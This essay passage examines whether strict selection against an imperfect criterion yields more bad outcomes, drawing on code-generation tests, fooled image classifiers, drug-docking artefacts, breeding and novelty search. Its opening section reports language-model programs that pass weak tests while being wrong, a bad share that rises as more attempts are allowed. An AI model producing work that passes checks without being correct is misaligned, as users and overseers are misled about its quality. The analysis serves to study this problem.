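Programming provides something close to the hidden-criteria test. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of small programming tasks, and each task comes with tests that a correct program should pass. Researchers later added many more tests to both sets because the original ones missed errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests as the criterion and the extended tests as the measure of true value. Language models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. Among the programs that pass the original tests, the fraction that fail the extended ones is a bad share in the commenter's sense.

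One program, for example, was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or were too slow on large inputs.

The bad share was higher for weaker models. This limits what a weak model can achieve by trying until a program passes, since the result is only as good as a random pick from its passing programs. If a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than those passing programs are, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. On both sets of tasks, several models could not catch up with the first attempts of GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison. The rates come from models released by 2024 and are probably out of date, but the limit applies to any model and any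 tests that let errors through.

Selection still helped. Every correct program passes the original tests, so on any one task

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{pass})} \geq P(\text{correct}).$$

A program that passes the visible tests is at least as likely to be correct as one chosen without testing. If a few of the hidden tests are moved into the visible set, fewer programs pass, but all the correct ones still do, so the share of bad programs can't rise. More generally, if a good program is one that meets all the requirements, narrowing the search by adding genuine requirements never increases the share of bad programs it returns on a given task.

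A hidden-criteria test can show that stated and hidden requirements conflict only if it counts the hidden ones separately. Suppose 100 applicants meet at least three of a firm's five stated requirements, and 50 of them meet all the hidden ones. Of the 20 who meet all five stated requirements, 8 meet all the hidden ones. If the firm counts as good only those who meet every stated and hidden requirement, requiring all five stated requirements instead of three raises the good share from 8% to 40%. That share was bound to rise, because all 8 good applicants are among the 20. If the firm looks at the hidden requirements alone, the share that meets them falls from 50% to 40%.

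### Trying until something passes

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of returned programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts a model was allowed at each task. The search returned the first program that passed, or nothing if none did. The share rose even though attempts at the same task are independent and a passing program is no more likely to be wrong on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

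This happens because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The table uses invented figures for 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. On an easy task, half of all attempts pass, and 2% of the passing programs are wrong. On a hard task, one attempt in 100 passes, and 60% of the passing programs are wrong. The last column values a correct program at 1 and a wrong one at −4.

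| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a program that passes | Bad share | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 3% | 21.5 |
| 5 | 51 | 5% | 38.7 |
| 10 | 55 | 7% | 35.4 |
| 100 | 82 | 25% | −18.4 |

In the HumanEval experiment, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit on attempts was at most five for all four models, even if attempts cost nothing. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. The share of bad outcomes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

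This supports the claim about narrow searches in a form that neither Armstrong nor the commenter discussed. A passing program on a hard task has been more strongly selected, since a smaller fraction of attempts pass, and it is also more likely to be wrong. A search that continues until a program passes collects more of these results, although the wrong programs aren't at the top of any ranking and more attempts don't make any single task riskier. Similarly, a firm that kept every post open until somebody passed the test would end up with a larger share of lucky guessers in its difficult jobs than in its ordinary ones.

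The experiment also bears on whether outcomes that are good in stated ways tend to be good in unstated ones. Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow conventions for naming variables, commenting and keeping lines short, which the tests don't check. For every model and every convention, programs that passed only the original tests followed the conventions less well than programs that also passed the extended ones. This link between correctness and readability fits the view of the commenter who expected good properties to occur together. But nobody was selecting these programs for readability, and a search that rewarded neat formatting could weaken the link.

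More attempts do no harm when the criterion never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, comes close to this. If it rejects a correct proof, the model can try again, and any proof the checker accepts is valid. The bad share stays at zero however hard the theorem is or long the search runs, provided that the formal statement matches what people meant to prove.

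## Evidence from image classifiers, drug screening, breeding and evolutionary search

Unlike a proof checker, an image classifier gives top scores to some answers that anyone can see are wrong. The classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture a probability for each label on a list, such as "lion" or "library". Suppose a program alters a picture until the probability of "cat" is as high as possible. The classifier is then the criterion, and true value is whether a person sees a cat in the result. One participant in the debate about siren worlds proposed this as a test, reasoning that if the highest-scoring cat looks like a cat, the highest-scoring utopia might be pretty good too. A reader who had seen such pictures described them as mutant cats with three faces and five eyes.

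### Static that scores as a lion

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that would get high confidence scores from networks trained to recognise either photographs of objects or handwritten digits. They used evolutionary algorithms, which change pictures at random and keep the high scorers, and gradient ascent, which calculates how to change each pixel to raise the score. They found pictures that no person could recognise but that the networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, including white noise that one network labelled as a lion.

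So worthless images can get top scores from a classifier that does almost as well as people on ordinary photographs, even when nobody is trying to fool it. This supports the early steps of Armstrong's argument, but it doesn't show that the bad share rises with the threshold. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels is meaningless, so the bad share is practically 100% before any search begins and has almost no room to rise. If someone ranked a million real photographs by their "lion" score, most at the top would probably be lions. Both searches are strict and use the same classifier, but they select from different sets of images.

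Also, gradient ascent starts from one picture and changes it in small steps until it scores 99.99%, rather than choosing at random among all the pictures with that score. Even if most of those pictures showed lions, a search that began with static could still end with static.

Researchers have obtained recognisable pictures from strong searches without weakening the selection. One way is to change the criterion by training the classifier on pictures deliberately altered to mislead it, until small alterations no longer change its answers. Pictures optimised to score highly on such a "robust" classifier tend to look much more like the thing the label names.

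Another way is to change the source of the pictures. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a family of models that score how well a picture matches a description. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) recounts that people in the open-source community then used CLIP's scores to search among the pictures an image generator could produce. The generator had already learned what pictures usually look like, so the search had far fewer ways to end in static.

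*Direct Ascent Synthesis* produces pictures of many subjects in many styles without a trained generator. It adjusts the picture at many resolutions at once, from broad patches of colour down to single pixels, which changes how the search moves from one candidate to the next.

This is good evidence for the commenter's view that strong selection isn't enough to ruin the result. But the researchers could look at the static, see that it wasn't a lion and try something else. Armstrong's searchers have no better way to check a result than the test they used to find it. Pictures are also an unusually easy case, because a picture only has to look like a lion to people, whereas a world that looks happy to people may still be a bad outcome.

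### Testing molecules at every score

Drug discovery comes closest to directly measuring the bad share at different thresholds. Chemists often begin by looking for small molecules that bind to a particular protein. A *docking* program tries a model of each molecule in thousands of positions in the protein's binding site and estimates how well it fits. Suppliers now list billions of molecules that have never been made but can be made to order. Chemists can dock the whole list, then buy and test a few dozen or a few hundred. The docking score is the criterion, and true value is how strongly the molecule binds in a laboratory test. The *hit rate* is the fraction of tested molecules that bind well enough, so the bad share is one minus the hit rate.

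Most teams test only the top-scoring molecules, so they cannot compare a strict threshold with a loose one. The first large test across the whole range of scores used the D4 receptor, a protein that responds to dopamine. Chemists used docking software to score 138 million molecules, then tested 549 of them from 12 score bands. In 2021, Alon, Lyu and colleagues did the same for the σ2 receptor, a protein found in the nervous system and in many tumours (*Structures of the σ2 receptor enable docking for bioactive ligand discovery*). They docked 490 million molecules and tested 484 from 14 bands. In both experiments, a hit was a molecule that displaced more than half of a radioactive marker from the receptor. The σ2 test was stricter because it used the molecules at a tenth of the concentration.

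Docking scores are energies, so a more negative score is better.

| Receptor | Docking score | Hit rate | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | −65 or better | 22–26% | 74–78% |
| D4 | −54 | 12% | 88% |
| D4 | −43 and worse | 0% | 100% |
| σ2 | Best band, about −65 | 27% | 73% |
| σ2 | Second-best band, about −60 | 61% | 39% |
| σ2 | Four worst bands | 0% | 100% |

The D4 results go against the claim. The bad share falls as the score improves, then levels off among the best scores. The chemists estimated from the fitted curve that about 453,000 molecules in the library, or one in 300, would count as hits. The bad share is therefore about 99.7% across the library, compared with about 76% in the top bands. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range from 188,000 to about a million hits, but the top bands have a smaller bad share than the library anywhere in that range. The same is true when a hit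 requires binding ten times as strong. The hit rate was then about 11% in the top bands, compared with about one in 900 across the library.

The σ2 results follow the same pattern until the best-scoring band, where the bad share rises from 39% to 73%. A stricter search returns a larger share of bad outcomes exactly when the candidates it excludes are better than those it keeps, as happens here when the threshold is tightened to exclude the second band. If the second band held ten times as many molecules as the first, a threshold that admitted both would have a bad share of 42%. The paper's abstract describes the hit rate as falling "smoothly and monotonically" with docking score and omits this exception, which is reported in the main text.

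Alon and colleagues traced the drop to a scoring error. A molecule has to shed the water around it before it can bind, which takes energy. The docking program calculated this energy in advance from only one of the hundreds of shapes each molecule can take. The result was far too low for some molecules, and many of those ended up in the best band. They moved down the ranking when the team recalculated the energy from the shape in which each molecule had docked.

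The size of the drop is less certain than its cause. The team chose most molecules by score alone but picked others by eye from the top of the ranking. In the top three bands, 67% of the molecules picked by eye were hits, compared with 33% of those chosen by score. Some of the difference between the first and second bands could therefore come from the mix of the two groups in each band. In the D4 experiment, the two groups had about the same hit rate, although the hits people picked tended to bind more strongly.

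### What happens at the top of a billion molecules

Chemists who test the same number of molecules from a larger library are selecting more strongly. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) examined how this changes the top of the ranking. They docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of increasing size. The best scores improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size, but the single best score improved faster, which turned out to be a bad sign.

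The molecules at the very top ranked there because of *artefacts*, errors that made them look much better than they were, rather than an unusually good fit to the receptor. In the σ2 screen of 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100, or one molecule in every 13 million screened, had a hydrogen atom in the wrong place in the computer model. Beyond the top 100,000, or about one in every 13,000, artefacts had almost disappeared.

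Lyu and colleagues distinguished these artefacts, which are rare but concentrated at the top of the ranking, from ordinary docking errors, which are common and spread throughout it. The small tests that chemists run before a large screen are unlikely to contain any artefacts, so they are hard to find in advance. They also differ between receptors, so correcting one kind of error doesn't prevent other kinds in the next screen. At D4, for example, the main problem was molecules bent into strained shapes.

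To show the effect of library size, they considered artefacts that make up 0.001% of the library. The table extends their example to a case where every artefact outranks every other molecule and chemists can test 100 molecules. In the fourth column, the chemists spread their choices, as Lyu and colleagues recommended, taking 20 from each of five ranges: ranks 1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000. In the last column, they choose at random from the top million.

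| Library size | Artefacts in library | Artefacts in the top 100 | Artefacts if choices are spread | Artefacts if choices are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10% | 2% | 0.001% |
| 10 million | 100 | 100% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100% | 60% | 1% |

In their own simulations, which drew artefacts' scores from probability distributions, spreading the choices reduced the share of artefacts in large libraries from 100% to 25–50%.

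The last column is a quantilizer, and it does better than spreading because it almost never picks from the first 10,000 ranks. For a library of a million, it amounts to no selection. For a library of a billion, it may sacrifice very little, since Lyu and colleagues suggest that the top million molecules might have similar scores and be about equally likely to bind. But the problem will return if chemists keep choosing from the top million as libraries grow. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, suppliers could now make more than 4 trillion molecules to order. At the same rate, 40 million of those would be artefacts, enough to fill the top million many times over. Chemists would have to choose from a fixed fraction of the library to keep the risk at 1%.

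An artefact is an error in the score, and a molecule with an inflated score might still bind. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. The researchers rescored top-ranked molecules with other physical calculations, which were unlikely to share the docking program's mistakes. They then tested 128 molecules, including 39 that the rescoring had flagged as probable artefacts. None of the 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did. Removing the flagged molecules therefore lowered the share without detectable inhibition from about 60% to 43%. The researchers chose how many flagged and unflagged molecules to test, so the 60% isn't an estimate for top-ranked molecules in general.

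So both 2014 diagnoses apply here. A better criterion removes many of the bad candidates from the top of the ranking, and a looser search avoids most of them even if no one knows what is wrong with the criterion.

### Do larger libraries give worse results?

The experiments that have compared libraries of different sizes found higher hit rates in the larger ones, even though artefacts might be expected to lower the hit rate as a library grows. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) docked 1.7 billion molecules against β-lactamase and tested 1,521 of them. An earlier screen had docked 99 million and tested 44. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and more potent hits, and the hit rate improved steadily with the docking score.

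*Virtual screening. Validated*, a blog post about the experiment, gives the hit rates as 22.4% and 11.4%. The smaller figure comes from only five hits among 44 molecules, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 25%, so the doubling could be partly or wholly chance. With 44 molecules from each screen, the rates were 47.7% and 11.4%, a much clearer difference. But people had picked some of the molecules in the larger screen by eye, so library size wasn't the only thing that changed. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* itself found that hit rates became stable only after several hundred tests.

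A screen against a cannabinoid receptor has the same weakness. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared libraries of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules. The larger library gave higher hit rates among the better-scoring molecules and yielded much more potent molecules, but the chemists had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

These results are compatible with a top 100 full of artefacts, because chemists can also test molecules ranked below the top 100. In the β-lactamase screen, 1,296 of the tested molecules came from the top 1% by score. That 1% contained 17 million of the 1.7 billion molecules, so chemists could select strongly and still avoid the very highest scores.

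A larger library helps only if the criterion is good enough. Before docking against D4, the chemists simulated how the top 1,000 molecules would change as a library grew. The top 1,000 usually contained more binders as the library grew if docking had separated known binders from similar non-binders well in small tests, but the results often got worse if it had separated them badly. A searcher with a weak criterion might therefore do better with a smaller pool, as Armstrong advised.

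Searching less also misses good molecules, as the D4 screen shows. To save time, the chemists tried docking only one representative of each family of similar molecules, which was 22 times faster. The 47 confirmed hits among the top 3,000 were then replaced by their families' representatives, which ranked more than a million places lower on average. Only two of the families with confirmed hits remained near the top. An earlier search of a smaller library, with 600,000 molecules, also produced a less potent result. Its first promising molecule activated the receptor at a concentration of 260 nanomolar, whereas the best one from the large library did so at 0.18 nanomolar.

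Stricter selection on docking scores lowers the share of bad molecules over most of the range, and the trend reverses only at the extreme top. It is unclear how far this applies to Armstrong's worlds. Molecules don't adapt to the scoring program, and a bad one usually just fails to bind and wastes a test. Nearly all molecules are bad to begin with, so even a ranking full of artefacts can hardly be worse than a random draw. Binding is also only the first requirement of a drug. A molecule that binds strongly may still be poisonous, and none of these experiments shows whether the share of poisonous molecules rises with the docking score.

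### Breeding for yield

Animal breeding differs from docking because each round of selection produces the candidates for the next. A breeder who wants more milk keeps the highest-yielding animals as parents, then selects again among their offspring. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw et al., 1998) reviews the effects on other traits in chickens, pigs and dairy cattle, and describes problems with metabolism, reproduction and health in animals selected for high production. It attributes these problems to limited resources, much as in the example of the farm with 20 fields. An animal that puts more of its resources into milk or muscle has less left for everything else.

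Geneticists have a standard formula for the change in a trait that the breeder ignores. If the breeder selects on yield, average fertility changes in each generation by

$$i\,h_Y\,h_F\,r\,\sigma_F,$$

where $i$ is the average yield of the chosen parents in standard deviations above the mean, $h_Y^2$ and $h_F^2$ are the heritabilities of yield and fertility, $r$ is the genetic correlation between them, and $\sigma_F$ is the standard deviation of fertility. Only $r$ can be negative when the breeder selects for higher yield, so it decides whether fertility rises or falls.

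Suppose the heritabilities are 0.36 for yield and 0.09 for fertility, the correlation is −0.3, and an animal counts as bad if its fertility is more than two standard deviations below the original average. If these quantities stay constant, the results after 20 generations are:

| Parents kept | Rise in yield (standard deviations) | Fall in fertility (standard deviations) | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
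| All | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Top half | 5.7 | 0.9 | 13% |
| Top tenth | 12.6 | 1.9 | 46% |

Even under the stricter rule, fertility falls by less than a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, which a breeder could easily overlook. After 20 generations, nearly half the herd is bad by this definition, although the strict breeder may still be better off overall because yield has risen so much. If the correlation had been +0.3, stricter selection would have reduced the bad share to about one in 20,000.

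Natural selection favoured healthy, fertile animals before anyone bred them for milk. A breeder who selects less strictly for milk therefore gets more health and fertility, like the cook who gets more time. Armstrong's random worlds did not go through any earlier selection of this kind.

The review is limited evidence about how often strong selection does harm, because Rauw and colleagues set out to collect only undesirable side effects. Breeders also have a remedy that fits the commenter's diagnosis. They can measure health and fertility and include them in the score they use to choose parents. This lowers yield somewhat, and it works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure.

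### Rewarding novelty in a maze

In evolutionary search, a program makes random variations on its best candidates, scores the results and repeats. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used it to find a controller that could steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, controllers scored higher the closer the robot ended up to the goal. In the other, a controller scored well if the robot ended up somewhere earlier robots hadn't, regardless of how close that was to the goal. In a maze with misleading dead ends, the search for novelty reached the goal far more often.

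In an invented example, the robot starts 10 metres from the goal in a straight line. A corridor leads towards the goal but ends at a wall 2 metres short of it. The route that does reach the goal starts by leading away from it.

| Where the robot ends up | Straight-line distance to the goal | Distance left to travel |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0 m | 0 m |
| In the dead end | 2 m | 38 m |
| At the start | 10 m | 30 m |
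| A little way along the right route | 14 m | 22 m |

Until a robot reaches the goal, the robots in the dead end score highest, although they have the furthest left to travel. The program therefore keeps varying their controllers and discards those of robots that had started along the right route. A search for novelty soon stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end, because others have already been there, and it keeps the robots that get further along the right route.

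Novelty search is broad in that it produces a greater variety of candidates. It does not lower a threshold, so this result does not support looser searches, and it can be quite strict about which candidates count as new. A threshold on distance would have to be 14 metres to accept the robot on the right route, and it would then accept every robot in the table, leaving no selection.

The maze also differs from Armstrong's problem in where the criterion goes wrong. A robot at the goal has the best possible score and is also the best possible outcome, so a program that could examine every controller and take the top scorer would certainly succeed. Closeness to the goal is misleading only among robots that haven't arrived. The narrow search fails because it never finds a top-scoring controller, whereas siren worlds are a danger to searches that do find the top scorers.

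Variety helps here because the experimenters can tell for certain when a robot has succeeded. They let the search wander and stop when a robot reaches the goal, which amounts to a varied pool with a very strict and reliable threshold. If the final test were an inspector's impression, a more varied pool would also be more likely to include something that fools the inspector. Novelty is also useful in a small enclosed maze because a robot soon runs out of new places, and one of them is the goal. If candidates differed in 30 independent yes-or-no features, there would be about a billion combinations, and a search for novelty alone could spend nearly all of its time on ones that nobody wants.
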